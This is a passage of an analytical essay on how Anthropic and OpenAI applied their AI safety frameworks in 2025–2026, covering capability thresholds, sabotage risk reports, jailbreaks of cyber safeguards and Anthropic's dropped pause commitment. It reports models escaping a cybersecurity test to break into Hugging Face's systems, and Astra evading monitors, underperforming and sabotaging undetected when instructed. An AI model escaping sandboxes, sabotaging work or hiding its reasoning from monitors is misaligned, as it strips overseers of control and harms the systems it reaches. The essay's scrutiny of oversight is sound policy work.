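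This meant that much less depended on the survey. A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security and an affirmative case about unintended goals. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and the sabotage report was to serve as the case. Anthropic compared this approach with its caution over Opus 4. It denied that the model had crossed the threshold, but set out to meet the requirements that would have applied if it had. The main difference was that it published the report on 10 February, after the launch.

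In the report, sabotage means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model that writes much of a company's code might hide a weakness in it or distort the results of safety research. Anthropic first argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, and that earlier Claude models showed no signs of such goals in wide use. It then reports that neither its own tests nor outside testers found such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. Finally, it argues that the model is not good enough at carrying out complex long-term plans, or at reasoning without leaving a trace, to do ambitious harm while the company is monitoring it. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

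The report still relies partly on subjective judgements about capability. Two of its main claims are that the model could not conceal its goals and that it could not carry out long plans, and Anthropic supports both partly by citing the model's unreliability on complex tasks. A survey respondent who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have reason to doubt these claims too. But Anthropic supports the report's argument in several other ways, whereas it based the threshold decision mostly on one survey. Anthropic also warns that its argument from earlier models' good record works only while each new model resembles the last, and could not justify releasing all future models.

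METR's separate *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. Like any safety case, Anthropic's report lets reviewers challenge one claim at a time. Its disadvantage compared with a yes-or-no classification is that no result automatically stops the release, so Anthropic decides for itself whether "very low but not negligible" is low enough.

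### When the threshold outlives its test

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In that month's Risk Report, it asked whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, and also whether the model could fully automate, or was very close to fully automating, the activities needed for research in key fields, with AI research as the early indicator. The second threshold is higher because a company could replace all its junior researchers and still need experienced ones to choose the projects. Anthropic said that if it became less confident that a model was below this threshold, its Risk Reports would have to become more comprehensive.

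Raising the threshold makes saturated tests less urgent. A model that might replace a junior researcher is a borderline case under the old definition but falls well below the new one. The change may be justified, because the old definition described a job at one company and the new one is closer to the harm Anthropic fears. But it also makes METR's objection more pressing, since a model could accelerate research enormously without ever fully automating it.

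External review did not become automatic either. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on Anthropic's August report, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. He also complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic took precautions under uncertainty when it had already prepared or promised them. When it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the first weapons threshold, it applied the safeguards it had prepared. It could barely rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6, so it wrote the report it had promised. It also called the case for ruling out the higher weapons threshold for Opus 4.6 less clear than it would like and admitted to substantial uncertainty, but it did not act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Doing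 so would have required ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built or specified in version 2.2 of its policy.

That pattern would worry anyone who hoped the burden of proof would work the same way however much a decision demanded of the company. But an honest developer might have done the same, because the evidence on weapons was better than that on automated research. The protocols written with Opus 4.6 still contained several times as many critical failures as Anthropic's limit allowed. Three decisions are too few to tell whether Anthropic was responding to the evidence or to how much each decision demanded of it.

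A threshold can still constrain a developer after its tests are saturated, because version 2.2 counts a model as over the threshold unless the developer can show otherwise. But the developer decides what evidence is sufficient, and can choose a new kind after the old kind has become inconvenient. A stricter rule would require the developer to set the passing mark for any replacement test before running it. For the survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to say in advance how many positive answers were too many and whether it would also question the people who answered "no". Five of the 16 people surveyed gave a positive answer at first, and Anthropic had set no number to compare that with.

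## OpenAI's cyber thresholds from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set passing marks for its cyber tests in advance. In February 2026 its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them, and the company applied stronger safeguards although it was not certain that the model needed them. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI was strict in classifying both models. Critics mainly disputed what those classifications required of the company, because its framework is much clearer about when stronger duties begin than about what satisfies them.

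### What High and Critical require

OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so that attackers no longer need as many skilled people. A Critical model can defeat well-defended systems on its own. The framework of April 2025 attaches different duties to the two levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
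| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model against theft, guard against misuse when releasing it, and guard against misalignment when using it internally on a large scale |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

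Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI promised to halt development until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which is an unusual end condition for a pause commitment. Elsewhere, the framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying them is presumably not enough. But the framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards. Its appendix covers safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Although a reader in 2025 could tell roughly what would halt development, the framework did not define the safeguards needed to resume it.

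Even the High standard is loose. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The framework does tell staff to choose a measure and a passing mark for each safeguard, but they do this for a particular deployment, when the company probably already has a launch in mind.

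### A High model, as a precaution

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI chose its cyber tests. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then matched each skill with a benchmark. One uses competition puzzles, another uses simulated networks that the model tries to break into, and the third tests consistency by having the model repeatedly attack real flaws in web applications.

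GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks, whereas earlier models had each failed at least one. It broke into 12 of the 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the puzzles, and the success rate on web applications was 90 per cent, up from 87 per cent.

That last difference is small. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough, so if the company used the same passing mark for both models, the mark was between 87 and 90 per cent. Each figure comes from three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about 3 attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. A panel that wanted to avoid the High label could have argued that the difference was due to chance.

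OpenAI could also have pointed out that these benchmarks are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks mostly lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and OpenAI regarded success on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on realistic, multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is decent evidence that passing marks set in advance can constrain a developer even when it has arguments for ignoring them.

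OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse, so the designation did not require it to hold the model back. Like Anthropic, it took the precaution when its safeguards were ready. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous exchanges, and identity checks for people who often use the model's riskier abilities.

The company had much more freedom in deciding whether those safeguards were good enough. Testers it hired spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks for the monitor. They submitted 21 attempts, of which 6 succeeded completely and 14 partly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. That jailbreak worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

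OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The company reasoned that jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that it could still detect people who used one and fix any it learned about. This may be right, since someone who needs 200 tries will probably attract attention. But no number of successful jailbreaks would have obliged the group to decide otherwise, whereas it was clear what missing a mark on a capability test meant.

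### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within days of the release, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a High cyber model without the misalignment safeguards required for one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning that it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyber attack, without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this. The company had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

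The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the column of OpenAI's framework that describes the risk. A model with both cyber capability and long-range autonomy, OpenAI explains there, could get past the barriers and monitors that constrain it, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. The column that lists duties requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI reads the duty as extending only as far as the risk that justifies it. People do interpret rules by their purpose, and OpenAI may well have meant this one that way when it wrote the framework.

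The rest of the framework fits the Midas Project's reading better. In a separate table, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI could object that this requirement is in the row about long-range autonomy and so assumes a model has it. The appendix is stronger evidence, because it lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and suggests supporting the claim with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex in a safeguards report, with evidence, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. Under OpenAI's later interpretation, a model without demonstrated autonomy needs no such report.

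OpenAI would have struggled to write a safeguards report on internal deployment. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for such a report. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found little covert deception but greater skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It warned that this could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. None of these results shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a severe attack unaided.

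OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out High capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated any. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to autonomy too, it probably could not have ruled it out, and the misalignment safeguards would have applied even on its own interpretation. The company was more cautious about capability, for which it had safeguards ready, than about autonomy, for which it did not. Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 followed a similar pattern.

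Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI's leadership could easily have amended the framework, but readers would then have seen the company drop a safeguard just before a model needed it, as Anthropic did with its insider standard. OpenAI avoided this by reinterpreting the existing wording, although it disclosed the reinterpretation on the day of the release.

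### A voluntary promise with legal force

The dispute mattered more than earlier arguments about safety frameworks because of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Nolan explains that the law requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's framework targets much larger harms.

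Under this law, a developer still chooses what to promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called its requirements a very low floor, since a company can adopt any plan and change it at any time, as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it. A waiver that the framework does not allow could therefore be illegal, while an amendment removing the same safeguard could be lawful if the company makes it in time. This is an improvement, because outsiders can see amendments more easily than waivers. But the risk of being fined for breaking a precise promise also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, and a regulator cannot easily prove that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

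The law gives California's Attorney General the kind of power over a developer that journal editors had over the medical researchers in the COMPare study. In February the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July and reported no finding by any authority. Unless an authority has since acted without announcing it, OpenAI's reading of its own framework remains legally untested.

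### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt their development.

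The framework gives OpenAI some room to disagree. Johnston thought the models would count as Critical on a plain reading, but he noted that the exploits might not have covered "all severity levels". The most serious flaws give an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had shown they could exploit any of those. A single incident is also weak evidence that a model can defeat many critical systems.

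These doubts matter less under the other half of the definition, which has no severity requirement. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. To deny that the models met this condition, OpenAI would have had to argue that the targets were not hardened, that the attack was not novel, or that the models had needed more guidance. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that if the breach did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

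OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers and a board committee. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, but it did not give a level for the unreleased model. In September it said that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, was the first model it had designated Critical. OpenAI had evidently not designated the unreleased model Critical, and it did not explain why in either announcement.

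The framework did not require a quicker answer. OpenAI's panel decides when to order a deeper study of a model that may be near the Critical threshold, and it has no deadline for reassessing a model after an incident. The experiments on hidden payoffs showed that people readily avoid information that would oblige them to act. Requiring a reassessment within, say, two weeks of any serious breach by a model would make such avoidance harder.

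The breach also changed how the February dispute looked, because OpenAI's models had now caused harm by acting on their own during an internal test, the general kind of danger that misalignment safeguards exist to prevent. Johnston asked where those safeguards were, since the models had reportedly operated independently for days and so seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored all uses of its models with tools. It also said, based on tests it ran after the breach, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

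OpenAI might not have avoided the breach even if it had accepted the Midas Project's reading in February. The disputed duty concerned large-scale internal deployment, and the company could have argued that a security test did not qualify. But to write a misalignment safeguards report for each High model, someone would have had to list the ways the model could do harm inside the company, and might then have raised the unmonitored tests.

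### What OpenAI stopped

After evaluating Astra in early August and considering expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. By then it was already restricting its research because of the breach, so the later effects of the breach and of this conclusion overlap.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
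| After the July breach | OpenAI pauses many research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, and for two weeks pauses some training of its latest models |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads are still on hold; it says that it will change the framework |
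| 28 August | It restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It begins to release Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns before. The company described the burden in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of its research had to move to more isolated computers. It also introduced monitors that examine what a model is doing at every step and can call staff to stop it. These added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work they covered.

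But OpenAI stopped less than the phrase "halt further development" suggests, pausing only the Astra work that failed the new security requirements. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and the company then resumed smaller-scale work. The run it held back longest was for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release.

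Whether this kept the promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days earlier and had little left to halt. If "cannot rule out" was enough, as it had been for the High threshold in February, the duty began on 7 August, and all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced that day were the standard, so work that met them could continue. But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, so it was still setting part of the standard during August.

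The breach probably caused more of the stoppage than the threshold did. OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training systems. It linked its August measures to both events, but told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. The decisions most clearly due to the threshold came on 7 August, when OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, beyond the training and tests it already covered. A company without a threshold might have done the same after such an embarrassing month, but it would have had no obvious reason to tell the public the morning after an internal assessment.

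### The standard that Astra met

The case for designating Astra Critical was strong, and OpenAI did not look for ways to avoid the designation. The model scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, or demanded proof for "all severity levels".

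On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, the same phrase it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, a High model. It said Astra's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI did not say what test result would show that it had missed them.

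OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

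Readers cannot tell from the refusal rate of 91.5 per cent whether Astra passed. If OpenAI had set a pass mark of 95 per cent in 2025, the model would have needed more work, but with a mark of 90 per cent it would have been ready. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The real danger is smaller, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult prompts and has other defences behind the refusals. The simulation result is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would get through 100 independent tests without a violation about once in 20.

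Most of the evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, much as NASA's reviewers compared each flight's damage with that on earlier flights. Sol is an especially poor baseline because it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Astra is also more capable and so needs stronger restraints, which means it could behave much better than Sol and still not be safe enough.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI saw this mainly under such instructions, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But the monitors that read this reasoning were among the main safeguards for a Critical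 model. A standard written beforehand could have set a limit on how well a model could evade them.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain in more detail how the simulation related to the model's training. It also added that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI recorded the revision openly in a dated log, but the revision came too late to affect the decision.

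OpenAI judged the safeguards itself. Its leadership has the final say on a release and also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The people who assess a launch therefore depend on those who may want it. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but it did not need their approval. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Lawmakers in Congress were only stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

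### A costly stop or a convenient pass

Supporters of thresholds can point to what OpenAI did in August. It had defined Critical more than a year earlier, when it had no model at that level, and it interpreted the definition broadly when Astra came close. It then publicly delayed its most advanced model, at considerable cost. Many companies under competitive pressure would have kept the assessment private.

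A sceptic can point out that OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first warning and two days after designating the model Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so the company had announced the outcome before it finished strengthening the safeguards. It then decided which safeguards were sufficient when the model was finished or nearly finished, test results were coming in and a launch was expected. Participants in the hiring experiments had similar freedom when they ranked the qualifications after seeing the applicants.

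The sceptic's account of the release is better, because nothing written in advance determined whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI may still have made the right decision. An honest panel might have approved the launch on the same evidence, and OpenAI may have rejected earlier versions of the safeguards without saying so. But outsiders cannot tell an honest panel from one that wanted to approve the launch.

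A detailed Critical standard written in 2025 would probably have been wrong, which also gave OpenAI a good reason not to write one. Its April 2025 framework allowed the company to address a route to harm with a single type of safeguard. One type was restricting what a model could reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment). In July, models escaped from such an environment, and OpenAI learned that it also needed monitoring. The arrangement that failed might have met a standard based on sandboxing. The usual argument for case-by-case judgement is that rules written in advance may be wrong, and the July breach supports it.

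OpenAI also had an alternative to using a standard written in 2025 or applying one in private at the last moment. Between 7 August and the release, it could have published what a Critical model's safeguards had to achieve and then run the final tests. That standard would have included the lessons of the breach. OpenAI would still have written it with Astra in mind and could have chosen requirements it expected to meet, but it would have taken some risk of failing in public.

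### A framework still waiting for its new version

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as rewriting the company's main safety document, now that models were approaching or reaching the document's Critical thresholds. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had anticipated making an update before that point. But when it designated Astra Critical two weeks after the August statement, the word "framework" in *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

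OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that the company had released another Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. So OpenAI had apparently released two Critical models under a framework with no Critical standard.

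The fullest later account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November. It describes a process and is not a new version of the framework, so it may not bind the company in the same way, but its differences from the April 2025 text suggest how OpenAI is rewriting the framework. In the April 2025 text, the strictest duties depend on a model's capability, and only a Critical model needs safeguards throughout its development. The November process has one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can access. OpenAI says it now uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

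This covers the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because a model can do harm during a test long before anyone decides to release it. It also relies more on judgement. "Sufficient" still has no stated passing mark, and OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework gives the group a role in every covered deployment. The firmest rule in the November account is to train frontier models with no live internet access, which OpenAI calls the responsible approach. Unlike a capability threshold, this rule applies however a model scores, and an auditor could check it by inspecting the network.

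Around the start of December, OpenAI called on other leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. They would first have to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. With Astra, OpenAI had built and assessed the safeguards only after discovering that the model might have crossed the threshold, and it released Astra although the model was harder to monitor than the one before.

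## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

OpenAI's December proposal was meant to spare careful companies a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic had responded to the same problem in February 2026 by dropping its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training or deploying models if it could not make them acceptably safe. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful rivals. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, reporting that the promise had put Anthropic under pressure to find that its models were not dangerous. If he is right, a strict rule can distort the measurements it relies on.

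### What changed in the text

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such general promise. Instead, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks every leading developer should adopt.

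Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own commitments on AI that automates research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state or the developer's own staff up to the chief executive, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises to research better security, record all its critical development work, check its models' behaviour and publish a report on the results.

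| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, another for dramatically faster progress | A single threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
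| Argument that the model's own goals pose an acceptable risk | Required once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended for the industry at the new threshold |

Anthropic weakened its promises about more capable future models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

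In return, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic does not consider them hard commitments, but it says it will report whether it meets them and will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its own staff use. In it, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risk and admit when a model is dangerous, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models, but a finding of high risk does not by itself oblige them to stop.

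The requirement for outside experts to review Risk Reports has good terms but applies very late. Review is required only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one above the new threshold for automated research, and has had so much removed from its public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They may criticise the company's conduct publicly and publish anything else except confidential details.

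A narrower pause commitment remains in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The appendix does not require a delay if one rival is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is.

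This reverses the burden of proof. Version 2.2 treated uncertainty about a model as a reason not to release it without stronger safeguards, but the appendix removes the duty to wait when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals. Companies reveal little about their unreleased models, so Anthropic will usually be uncertain and the duty will probably seldom apply.

### The case for withdrawing the promise

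Karnofsky set out his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself, not the company. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later.

He says he wanted safety frameworks to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause was never a main aim. In his view, none of this requires an unbreakable promise, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target. He also thinks that rigid commitments do harm when they rest on wrong guesses about the future. Staff then work on the wrong precautions, or follow the wording of a rule they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose.

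Karnofsky's best example of a useful target is the ASL-3 work on jailbreaks, which was hard but possible. By contrast, staff understood the next thresholds, for ASL-4, to require defences against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the defences in that time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The work lost its urgency, and teams could try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

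Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the rewrite's harshest critics, agrees that the target could not be met. He wrote in reply that he had told people for years that no company could resist state-backed hackers while developing AI at this pace, and that Anthropic's employees had dismissed him. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's old ASL-4 standard with SL4, one level lower, so RAND's judgement does not settle whether ASL-4 was possible.

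It is also unclear whether difficulty caused the loss of motivation. Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 largely undefined, and Karnofsky calls its goals abstract as well as daunting. People who do not know what would count as success can lose urgency even when success is possible. A clearer standard might have helped even if the pause commitment had stayed the same.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard days before releasing Opus 4. Some staff had believed that the standard required protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, which Karnofsky thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. His view makes it more likely that Anthropic would have missed a stricter standard, a possibility that its published explanation of the amendment did not mention.

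Karnofsky also now expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. The people who designed these policies had imagined that a model would cross a recognisable line and that the company could then raise the alarm. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive. The public record on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 fits the idea of a grey zone well.

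The right course for a developer in the grey zone is more debatable. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and would help its rivals to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks it would lose influence, because a proposal to end the race is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead. Nobody has tested these predictions. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he does not trust himself to write a reliable trigger for one. A commenter called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk, no company can know that it is acting safely, and that this is a poor reason to abolish the limits.

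Karnofsky and Anthropic explain the change somewhat differently. In the policy, Anthropic attributes it to a collective action problem, because the overall danger depends on what all developers do. Karnofsky says his main reason was to correct design flaws, and that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies near the front would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever assurances they received. Different people at Anthropic may sincerely have had different reasons. But if the main fault was in the design, pressure from competitors is less of an excuse.

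### Pressure on the measurements

Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He later said he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives.

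A pause commitment removes discretion once a model crosses the threshold, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decided whether a model had crossed it. The more a finding would hurt the company, the stronger the motive to avoid it. A strict rule can therefore move motivated reasoning from the release decision to the measurement, where outsiders have more trouble seeing it. Koessler and colleagues had warned of this on theoretical grounds, and Karnofsky describes it from inside a company.

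He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He may be right, but several reasonable calls can still add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a panel may treat a model as below a threshold if it estimates less than a 10 per cent chance that the model is above it, and a neutral panel would put that chance at 15 per cent. A panel with an interest in clearing the model judges whether a test was too easy, how far to trust an alarmed expert, and how much the model would gain from better tools. If each judgement lowers the estimate by 15 per cent of its value, which is well within the range of honest disagreement, the result is 0.15 × 0.85³, or about 9 per cent, and the panel clears the model even though each judgement was defensible.

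Karnofsky's testimony is candid, since few insiders admit that their company had a reason to misjudge danger. But the admission also served his purpose, because he had sought this change for a year and the pressure was one of his arguments for it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee who favoured the rewrite, supports him in general terms. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Thomas as saying that the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". No published document shows that the pressure changed a particular assessment, and the claim that it changed none relies on Karnofsky's word.

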